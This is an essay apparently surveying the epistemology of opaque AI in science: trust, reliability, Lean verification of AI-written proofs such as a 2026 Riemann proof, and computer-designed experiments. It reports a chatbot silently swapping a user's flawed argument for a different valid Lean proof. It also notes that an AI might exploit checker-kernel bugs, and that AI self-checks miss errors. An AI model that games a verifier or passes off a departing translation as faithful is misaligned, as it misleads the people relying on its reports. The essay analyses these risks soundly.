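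The quality of the comparison depends on the map. Developers can test the map by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the classifier gets worse. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, objects that such methods only estimate how the output would change if the input changed, so people still have to infer what the system is responding to. A radiologist can give her reasons and explain why plaques matter, so nobody has to infer those reasons by estimating how she would read a different scan. But her stated reasons may be a rationalisation, and hardly anyone tests her by covering parts of scans, so in that respect people may know more about the classifier than about her.

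Peters thinks developers need more than a high score to earn trust. Their model should be accurate, AI experts should have validated it, scientists should have helped design it, and someone should keep monitoring and constraining it. It should also come with understandable and reasonably faithful explanations, though he admits that current methods may be far from providing them. Since all empirical science involves some uncertainty, he treats trust as a matter of degree. AI-based research might deserve less trust than purely human research and still deserve enough. This is plausible, but uncertainty about an opaque system's results can differ from ordinary empirical uncertainty. A pollster can state her margin of error because she knows how she drew her sample, whereas users of an opaque system may not know which cases to be uncertain about.

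Peters also worries that Koskinen's view lets companies off too lightly, because they could build an opaque system and then point to its opacity when asked to answer for it. Her distinction between moral and epistemic responsibility removes part of this worry, because a company would still owe compensation for the harm it caused. But it could say that nobody should have expected it to vouch for the system's claims, even when it had chosen the training data and decided how much to test the system.

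### Is a record of reliability enough?

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists may rely on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. This view, which they called *computational reliabilism*, does not require trust in Koskinen's sense. Scientists can show reliability through checks that people can follow without understanding the process itself. They can check that the software does what its designers intended and that its outputs match the world. They can also vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold up, look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed, and draw on expert knowledge.

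Koskinen agrees that this is how scientists use such systems. She rejects it as a full account because it ignores the difference between trust and reliance and does not say who is responsible. This objection will not persuade someone who doubts that science needs the kind of trust she describes.

Duede has an objection that does not depend on her view of trust. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but not because of a good record alone. Suppose a program reads 10,000 randomly chosen scans without a mistake. One can then be 95% confident that its error rate on scans from the same source is below about 0.03%. But if a rare tumour appears in one in 20,000 scans, there is a 61% chance that the test did not include one. Scans from another hospital may also differ in ways the test did not cover. Models with equally good test scores can behave very differently on new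 data, and it is hard to predict which will fail because nobody can read off the rules they have learned.

We have grounds for trusting other sources beyond their track record. In a Geiger counter, physics ensures that radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas whenever the conditions are right. Nobody can follow every step of a computer simulation, but people know its equations and why the numerical method gives approximate solutions to them. When an expert makes a claim, other experts can examine her evidence and reasoning. Duede argues that we have none of these grounds for trusting a neural network. No direct physical process links it to the protein whose shape it predicts, nobody knows what principles its learned procedure applies, and nobody can inspect its reasons, if it has any. He concludes that relying on deep learning requires a new kind of justification, and he sees a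 promising start in experiments on the models.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies that opaque AI poses a new problem for social epistemology, and offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that trust depends on whether someone has shown by experiment that the system is reliable in the given context, and whether the researchers who tested it can be trusted to have done so properly. The testers do not need to understand the network.

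This is probably the best reply to Koskinen. It keeps the most convincing part of her view, that some accountable person should stand behind each contribution, but changes what that person answers for. However, the testers answer only for the context they tested. Mo cites a 2025 study of 74 structures of a family of cell receptors, which found that the later AlphaFold 3 captured their overall shape but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. Vouching for the shapes would therefore not cover the binding, which a drug designer needs to know about.

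### When nobody has the understanding

When a physicist takes a theorem on trust, some mathematician has usually worked through the proof and understands it, even if the physicist doesn't know who. With an AI system, there may be no one who has that understanding. The philosophers Boge and Grünke call a process *fundamentally* opaque if no one can know everything relevant to it. They distinguish this from a process that is opaque only to a particular person.

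Under Ortmann's proposal, Hardwig's chain of trust ends with a person who has evidence about the system rather than about the claim. She can say that 95 out of 100 predictions like this one were right, but she cannot explain why this one should be right, the way a mathematician can explain why a theorem is true. AlphaFold's own confidence scores help, but Mo notes that even high-confidence predictions contain errors the scores do not reveal.

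The lack of understanding also makes errors harder to correct. If a conventional simulation gives an absurd result, researchers can often trace it to a particular parameter, fix it and work out which earlier results it affected. When a neural network makes a mistake, they may be unable to tell which of its other outputs share the fault. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a blog post on the future of expert work, similarly argues that an answer to a problem at the research frontier remains fragile without surveyable steps, and that somebody very skilled needs to check it.

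*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts the lack of understanding and denies that it prevents scientific knowledge. The paper sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they are derivable from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

It gives up the claim about opacity, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge depends on its role in the community and not on what is in any individual's mind. On this view, an AlphaFold prediction could count as knowledge even if no one understood how the model produced it. This does not help a biologist who has found one bad structure decide which others to doubt, though it may be the right way to use the word "knowledge".

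### A telescope, a dead colleague and a withdrawn model

Duede notes that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and that the optics of the time could not explain refraction. Nobody, then, could have taken responsibility for a telescope if that meant fully understanding it. Galileo still seems to have been right to use one. Koskinen could reply that the opacity was temporary, since people later worked out the optics, but that cannot have justified Galileo, who could not have known they would. A better explanation is that he could point a telescope at a distant tower and then walk over to look, and that he had some reason to expect glass to affect light from a tower and light from Jupiter in the same way. There is much less reason to expect such regularity from a neural network, which may do well on a million photographs and then fail on one with a printed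 patch in it. The telescope is a counterexample to the demand that somebody understand every instrument, but not to Duede's claim that neural networks need more than a good record.

Suppose a medical team's statistician dies after analysing a drug trial, and none of her colleagues can follow the analysis. They can no longer question or sanction her, but they can still reasonably trust her work, because she was answerable for it while she was doing it and because another statistician can go through her code and notes. Suppose he finds that she left out twelve patients without saying why. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points without those patients and by 5 with them, her reasons hardly matter. If it has no effect once they are included, the result depends on a decision that only she could have explained, and the team should stop relying on that result. Even with a human colleague,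 trust in her character is not enough when the result depends on reasons nobody can recover.

Finally, suppose that a laboratory has used a company's AI model to sort 200,000 tissue images, and the company withdraws the model. The laboratory can no longer run the model on new images, cover part of an image to see whether the label changes, or find out how the model handles a kind of case that nobody had thought of. The arguments of Peters, Durán and Formanek, and Ortmann all depend on tests like these. A newer model cannot replace the old one as the second statistician replaced the first, because it may make different mistakes, and studying it would not show why the old model produced its labels. The laboratory has therefore lost something, although Koskinen's argument seems to imply that little has changed, because there was nobody suitable to trust before the withdrawal either.

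The loss is more serious if people can't check the labels without the model. If pathologists can check them, they could label a random 2,000 of the images themselves. If the model was wrong on 40, its error rate is about 2%, and very likely between 1.4% and 2.6%, so the laboratory can manage without the model. But if the model predicted which patients would fall ill in ten years' time, nobody can check those predictions yet. The laboratory can then rely only on the tests people ran before the withdrawal, and has to trust whoever ran them.

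Mo recommends that researchers record the model's version and settings, keep full logs of their exchanges with it, and archive the model itself where they can. She also recommends that companies maintain stable access for people who need to repeat the work. She warns that models accessed through a company's interface can change without notice, so a laboratory might lose the model it tested without knowing. The company can take responsibility for that loss even if none of its staff understand the model, because it decides whether anyone can test the same model again.

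## Checking a proof that no human can read

When a company withdraws an AI model, nobody can test the model again, but a proof it wrote is as easy to check as before. This makes mathematics an unusually favourable case for relying on opaque systems. Unlike a classifier's label on a tissue image, a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, and a computer can check them step by step if the proof is written in a suitable language. The result of the check does not depend on whether the author understood the proof, found it by luck or wanted to deceive people.

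### How a computer checks a proof

In formal verification, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from stated axioms. Lean, the system behind the announcements of autumn 2026, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, as well as a program that checks them. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems.

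Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. To write the statement, she defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some natural number k, and states that if a and b are even, so is a + b. To prove it, she writes a as k + k and b as m + m, gives k + m as the number whose double is a + b, and cites library theorems about reordering sums to show that (k + m) + (k + m) = (k + k) + (m + m).

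Lean passes the finished proof to its *kernel*, a small program that checks it. The kernel treats the statement as a specification and the proof as an object that has to fit it. It confirms that k + m is a natural number, that each cited theorem applies where she used it, and that the conclusion is exactly her statement. If she had offered k × m instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof. In practice, people and AI systems leave many small steps to *tactics*, programs that search for the missing pieces. An unreliable tactic does no harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

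Every chain of steps ends in axioms. Mathlib uses three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, and the third provides an element of any nonempty collection. An author can also add axioms, and someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, points out that a Lean command exposes this trick by listing all the axioms behind a theorem. It also warns about "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, and about tactics that hand part of the checking to the much larger compiler.

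None of this protects against a wrong definition. If the example had defined even numbers with a = k instead of a = k + k, every number would count as even. The kernel would still accept the theorem, even though the theorem would be worthless.

The kernel may have bugs, as Lean has had, so programmers have written other kernels from scratch in several languages. A presentation by Lean (2026) explains that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Agreement shows that the programmers implemented the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the rules are sound, because all the kernels implement the same ones.

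Another danger comes from the proof files. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one particular Lean proof, warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code in the files can spoil the verification. The remedy is to export the proof as data that cannot run and give it to a separate checker.

### Tymoczko's argument and its critics

Philosophers were arguing about computers in proofs long before Lean. Thomas Tymoczko, who held that the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable, drew a larger conclusion from this in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). His argument is roughly this:

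1. Mathematicians know the theorem only through a proof in which a computer established a key lemma, by showing that every configuration on a long list has a certain property.
2. No mathematician has surveyed that part of the proof, and none could.
3. So their reason for believing the lemma is that a reliable machine ran a correct program and gave this result. They know from experience, and not from mathematics, that the machine is reliable.
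4. So they know the theorem partly from experience, and mathematics is to that extent empirical.

Tymoczko thought mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof when they accepted the theorem, though he did not want them to give it up. To illustrate this, he imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, whose proofs eventually become too long for anyone else to check. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko saw no difference in form between citing Simon and citing a computer, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

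Paul Teller denied step 2, replying that mathematicians had surveyed the configurations with a computer's help. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker doubted that the proof introduced anything new. A mathematician who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper also relies on her eyesight, her memory and her record of calculating correctly. If such reliance makes a proof empirical, many proofs were empirical before computers existed.

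Tyler Burge rejected step 3 in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people have a default right to accept an intelligible message that a source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. Seeing or hearing the message only gives them access to it and is not part of their justification. Memory plays a similar role in a long proof. A mathematician on page 40 relies on her memory of page 2, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of her proof. On this view, if a computer's output ultimately comes from a rational source, such as the people who designed the program, someone who accepts it can know a theorem *a priori*, meaning that her justification does not depend on experience.

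Burge's default right does not help much with AI-made proofs, because it lapses when there is reason for doubt. Language models have produced many fluent proofs that were wrong, so a reader needs further grounds to accept another. The grounds available, such as a checker's track record or two machines getting the same result, seem to be empirical. So Tymoczko was probably right about step 3 in these cases. But Detlefsen and Luker's point still applies, because human referees also miss errors, and the evidence that they do is empirical too.

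Formal verification has changed what people have to trust. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem relied on programs written for that theorem alone. By 2005, Georges Gonthier had written the whole proof in the language of Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, so mathematicians no longer needed to trust those programs. For the proofs of 2026, the AI model is in Simon's position, but a mathematician who has a Lean file does not have to trust the model.

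### The Riemann proof

For numbers s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians have extended it to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

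On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading one line per second without sleeping would take 201 days. Alpöge dated the start of serious work to 6 October and the decisive step to 15 November. A day later he and Claude had a more general version. It covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes with a given remainder, but, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), not all the broader families of L-functions.

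The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof (Mint, 2026). According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the library compiles, the code proves the statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people had built the library independently and obtained the same proof file.

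The best evidence that the statement is right is that other people wrote it before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the theory of these functions in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. The American Institute of Mathematics used the same definition in a formal list of open problems, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, so he and Claude could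 not have made the problem easier by rewording it.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a log of his checks on the proof itself. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Two separately written checkers accepted the complete export, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3 minutes. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded its step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. A random hardware fault would be unlikely to produce the same file twice. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two further checks were still running on 22 November, including a replay of the complete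 export in Lean's official kernel, which had already accepted every file separately.

Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, while ENTER.CO attributes this guarantee to con-leche and nanoda. Mint follows the joint statement more closely and is probably right. The guarantee matters because it addresses a shared weakness of independent kernels, which all implement the same rules. But it cannot be absolute. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that such rules never lead to a contradiction must assume something beyond them.

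According to Understanding AI, Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but the rules the programs share could also be flawed, or Mathlib's statement could differ from what Riemann meant. Both seem very unlikely. AI somewhat increases the risk from bugs in the checkers, because a person writing a proof would rarely stumble on a flaw in a kernel, whereas a system that tries millions of variations until the kernel accepts one might find and exploit it. This is a good reason to use several checkers and to run them on an inert export.

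On the same day, another mathematician announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Datta (2026) writes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Masullo released it early, despite gaps in the logic. Specialists can read his draft, but they have much less reason to believe it than the 17 million lines that nobody has read.

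### How much of the length was necessary?

Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, described in IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The compact version has about 76,000 lines of code (113,000 with comments and blank lines), and the more readable one has about 300,000. By Sernau's count, the original had about 15 million lines on the same basis, so the compact version is roughly 99.5% shorter. It proves the same five theorems from the same three axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks were also favourable, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. So the figure is right, but Datta calls the authors a team of mathematicians without mentioning that they worked at Anthropic and that Claude wrote all of the code.

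Volunteers had tried to shorten the proof earlier but made little progress. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the library, while the rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Automatically removing unused code would have saved about 8%, but the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that cut across the original files, and packed the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

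The original length is therefore a poor measure of how deep the proof is. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version the *de Bruijn factor* (see the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Root.cz mentions a 1,155-page exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki. For each page of it, the original has about 15,000 lines of Lean and the compact version about 66. The compact version's ratio looks like that of a detailed formalisation, while the original's suggests enormous waste.

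When the two shorter versions of the code came out, no mathematician had read either from beginning to end. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) says that Alpöge has limited command of higher-rank automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists use. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought that the proof was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. Before the short versions came out, Rubinstein had started writing up the ideas with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

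Anthropic's mathematicians had worked differently on an earlier, more modest result about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague studied Claude's argument to understand it, while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. The formal check therefore confirmed an argument that people were also reading. With the Riemann proof, the check came first, and for some days it was nearly the only basis anyone had for judging the proof.

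### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code when it announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI concluded that, under certain conditions, the flow's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans", but that mathematicians seemed to agree it was correct, because the Lean code compiled.

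In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the code proves the theorem but deny that it verifies the paper's argument for it. They found places where the steps Lean checked differ from those in the paper.

One of these is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and the function φ whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the size of F and its derivatives. The paper's version uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem uses them up to order m + 5.

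Both proofs break F down into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and add up the contributions of all the waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most about (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Going from F to φ can multiply that size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by about |k|^m, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. The sum over all the waves is then finite, because in two dimensions any exponent below −2 is enough. The Lean proof arranges the sum so that the terms shrink like |k|^−4, which requires one more derivative of F.

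Lean has not verified the paper's version, which is stronger because it requires less information about F. That version still looks correct, since the calculation is short enough to check by hand. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains a false step.

Their other main example is harder to settle. Equation 10.19 bounds the effect of pressure in one part of the argument using a single measure of the difference between two flows. The corresponding Lean estimate also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof is different. Neither estimate obviously follows from the other. Someone who cites only the final theorem can rely on the Lean code, but anyone who wants to use equation 10.19 in other work has to check the paper's proof of it.

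Bastounis and colleagues also give an example small enough to check completely. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately false proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative on this range. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for a version in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative on this range.

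So the theorem was true, the Lean proof was valid, and the argument the user had asked the chatbot to translate was wrong. If the user had seen only that the code compiled, he might have concluded that his argument was fine. This is likely to happen whenever an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the original argument, so if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

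Alpöge avoided this problem at first by not publishing a written proof. Now that people are writing expositions of his code, the problem arises in the opposite direction, because an exposition could contain a false step even if every line of the code is correct.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

A *faithful translation* is a formal version of a statement or proof that has the same meaning as the original. Bastounis and colleagues claim that producing such translations automatically is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem.

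Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook with an endless list of polynomials. For each polynomial p, the textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r as 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r don't exist. They argue that a faithful translator should then refuse to translate the statement. To know when to refuse, the translator would have to find out whether the equation has no solution for some n, and a search can find a solution but can never show that there is none. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial on the list, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition makes the task harder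 without limit.

The mathematics appears sound, but it shows less than the claim suggests. The result concerns the worst case, in which a translator must handle every polynomial on the list. For a particular polynomial, the question may be easy. One of the paper's examples, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, has only two extra unknowns. It has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so it is easy to see that N does not exist. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop.

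The result also depends on a requirement, stated in the paper's appendix, that the translator always either give a faithful translation or report that none is possible. A translator that could also return "I don't know" could avoid every mistranslation by leaving some texts untranslated. That would often be good enough for mathematics that people want to rely on.

It is also doubtful that a translator has to settle whether N exists. A person can translate "the largest prime number is odd" into French without knowing whether there is a largest prime. A formal version could likewise state that N exists and mark the claim as unproved. Bastounis and colleagues would object, correctly, that Lean has then not accepted the passage as it stands. Still, it seems more natural to say that the textbook's claim lacks a proof than that it lacks a translation.

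However, the practical danger they describe is real. Mathlib has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If an AI system used it to define N, Lean would take N to be 0 and r to be 1 without warning, and would accept the proof. A reader would notice only if she looked up what the function does with an empty set. The arbitrary value of the zeta function at 1 follows the same convention, and Mathlib's statement deals with it explicitly.

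Experience suggests that people can check particular translations, but with effort. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Lemma 8.6, it described the mismatch in under four minutes, though they had already told it which lemma to look at. Confirming such findings by hand was slow. They also report that Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users who knew the subject soon found serious errors that the AI checks had missed. One of them looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single accurate formalisation.

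### What is left for people to check

A person who wants to rely on a formally verified theorem can leave the proof to the checkers. She should still look at the axioms, and above all she has to make sure that the formal statement is the one she means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is a few lines plus the definitions they use. Reading them takes skill, but a mathematician can survey them in Tymoczko's sense even though she cannot survey the proof.

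She can also test the definitions by seeing what follows from them. Loeffler and Stoll used theirs to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and a badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that proof. Sutherland later examined whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Lean users in the *Zulip Chat Archive* recommend publishing a "challenge file" that states the theorem using only Mathlib's definitions, so that everyone can see exactly what a proof must establish.

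The axioms need more attention in a later result, an extension of Alpöge's method to further zeta functions that the organisation Axiom Math announced on 29 November. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but relies on three additional axioms, which are supposed to express published theorems. Someone has to compare each axiom with the publication it comes from. If one is even slightly stronger than the published theorem, the whole extension could be wrong, and a kernel would not detect the error.

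Checking the statement will be hardest when an AI system has also invented the concepts, because there will be no earlier definitions to compare them with and no classical theorems to test them on. Suppose a system defines a "tame" equation by a page of conditions and proves that every tame equation has a solution. If two of the conditions contradict each other, no equation is tame, and the theorem is true but empty. Every checker would accept it. A mathematician could expose the mistake by asking for one example of a tame equation.

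## Testing hypotheses and experiments that no one can explain

A proof file contains everything a checker needs to decide whether a theorem follows from its axioms. No file can settle whether a drug works in the same way, because that depends on what happens in patients' bodies. A computer can recalculate a drug trial's statistics, but this does not show whether the patients took their pills. Similarly, proving that a set of equations implies a prediction does not show that the equations describe the world. Even an empirical claim that fits every observation so far can be false, and a later observation may overturn it, which cannot happen to a valid proof.

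VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof next to a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity", both from the same ten days in November. Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day or so. The framework will remain a candidate until someone derives a prediction from it and tests it, which could take decades. Testing methods also differ between fields. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, notes that biologists may need laboratory tests where doctors need clinical trials, and that no universal framework can verify every scientific claim.

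### Does it matter where a hypothesis came from?

The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Nobody believes in the ring because of the dream. Since the 1930s, when Hans Reichenbach drew the distinction, philosophers have separated the *context of discovery* (how someone came to an idea) from the *context of justification* (the grounds for believing it). Duede applied this to neural networks in 2023. He argued, as Koskinen does, that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests an idea that researchers then justify by other means. The argument is roughly this:

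1. How someone arrived at a hypothesis is not evidence for or against it.
2. A good test provides enough evidence to accept or reject a hypothesis, whatever its origin.
3. So if people test an AI system's hypothesis well, it does not matter that nobody can follow how the system arrived at it.

Premise 1 is not quite right. If half of one laboratory's drug candidates turn out to work, and only one in a hundred of another's, then a candidate from the first laboratory is more likely to work, both before testing and after candidates from both laboratories pass the same test. The origin of a hypothesis therefore matters even if nobody understands it. But people can measure a source's record without looking inside the source, so opacity matters little here.

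Premise 2 is harder to satisfy, because the test has to be independent of the AI, cheap enough to run, safe, and *severe*, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably fail it.

One test of an AI's hypothesis was almost perfectly independent of the AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents, a question that his team had spent most of a decade answering. The team had not published its answer, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same hypothesis first of five. The evidence for it already existed, so the AI could not have influenced the test. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* adds that the other suggestions were not very good, and that Penadés thought the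 system had combined pieces of published work.

Independence is weaker when an AI system also judges the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to check its own hypotheses against the literature and data (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is a sensible way to discard bad ideas before anyone pays for an experiment, but it will not catch an error that is also in the literature. Adding a robot does not fully solve the problem, because someone still has to interpret its measurements. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later questioned whether its developers had identified them correctly.

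### Quantum experiments designed by a computer

The physicist Mario Krenn has been using software to design experiments for over a decade. In late 2013, he and his colleagues in Vienna tried to entangle three photons, each of which could be in a superposition of three states. (Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measurements on them agree more closely than classical physics allows.) Scientific American recounts that they spent weeks designing set-ups on blackboards, all of which failed. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, which found a design overnight. His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the design was asymmetric although the state they wanted was symmetric, and suggested that people had missed it because they were biased toward symmetric designs. It took another four years to get the experiment working.

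A later program, PyTheus, starts with a quantum state that a physicist specifies. It builds the largest set-up it allows, as a graph whose points and lines represent parts of the experiment. It then calculates how far the output is from the desired state and adjusts the numbers attached to the lines until the difference disappears. According to *Virtual Reality for Understanding Artificial-Intelligence-driven Scientific Discovery* (2024), it looks for the sparsest graph that still produces the desired state. Anyone with some mathematics can follow this search, but people may have no idea why the design it finds should work.

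This happened when Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to look for a better form of *entanglement swapping*. In the standard method, proposed in 1993, an experimenter starts with two entangled pairs of photons and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each pair. The other two photons then become entangled, although they have never interacted. PyTheus produced a design with no entangled pairs at the start and no joint measurement. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong" (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). His team then analysed the design mathematically and found that it should work.

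The explanation turned out to be short. Four sources each occasionally emit a pair of photons, and the experimenters keep only the runs in which one photon arrives on each of four paths. In those runs, either sources 1 and 2 both fired or sources 3 and 4 did, since any other combination leaves a path empty. The photons' paths overlap so well that nothing records which of the two happened. The photons on paths 1 and 4 are both vertically polarised in one case and both horizontally polarised in the other. Quantum mechanics requires adding the two possibilities together when nothing distinguishes them, and the sum is an entangled state.

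Wang, Hou and colleagues built the experiment in Nanjing and reported it in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024). They measured a quantity that cannot exceed 2 unless the photons are entangled, and got 2.27, with an uncertainty of 0.08. The state they produced had a fidelity of 0.87 to the ideal one, where 1 would be perfect. When one of the two helper photons went undetected, the fidelity fell to 0.61, still above the 0.5 threshold for showing entanglement.

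This was a severe test, because a design that did not work would have been very unlikely to produce those numbers. Krenn co-wrote the paper, so the test was not fully independent of the people behind the design, but PyTheus had no influence on what the detectors counted.

The idea that made the design understandable also came partly from a computer. *Path identity*, the overlapping of paths so that nobody can tell which source produced a photon, goes back to experiments by Leonard Mandel and others. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Krenn says that a design found by his software first connected Mandel's technique with entanglement, and that he and his co-authors "just analysed what the computer has shown to us" when they published the idea in 2017. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the idea with designs for more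 complex states shared between several places, whereas the Nanjing experiment produced only the simplest kind.

### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Building a design to test it is much less practical when construction takes 20 years. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure ripples in space-time by comparing laser light in two arms, each four kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) searches for better designs using a new template that contains a vast number of them. The template is a grid of mirrors and beam splitters. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror perfectly transparent in effect removes it, so changing the numbers can also change the layout.

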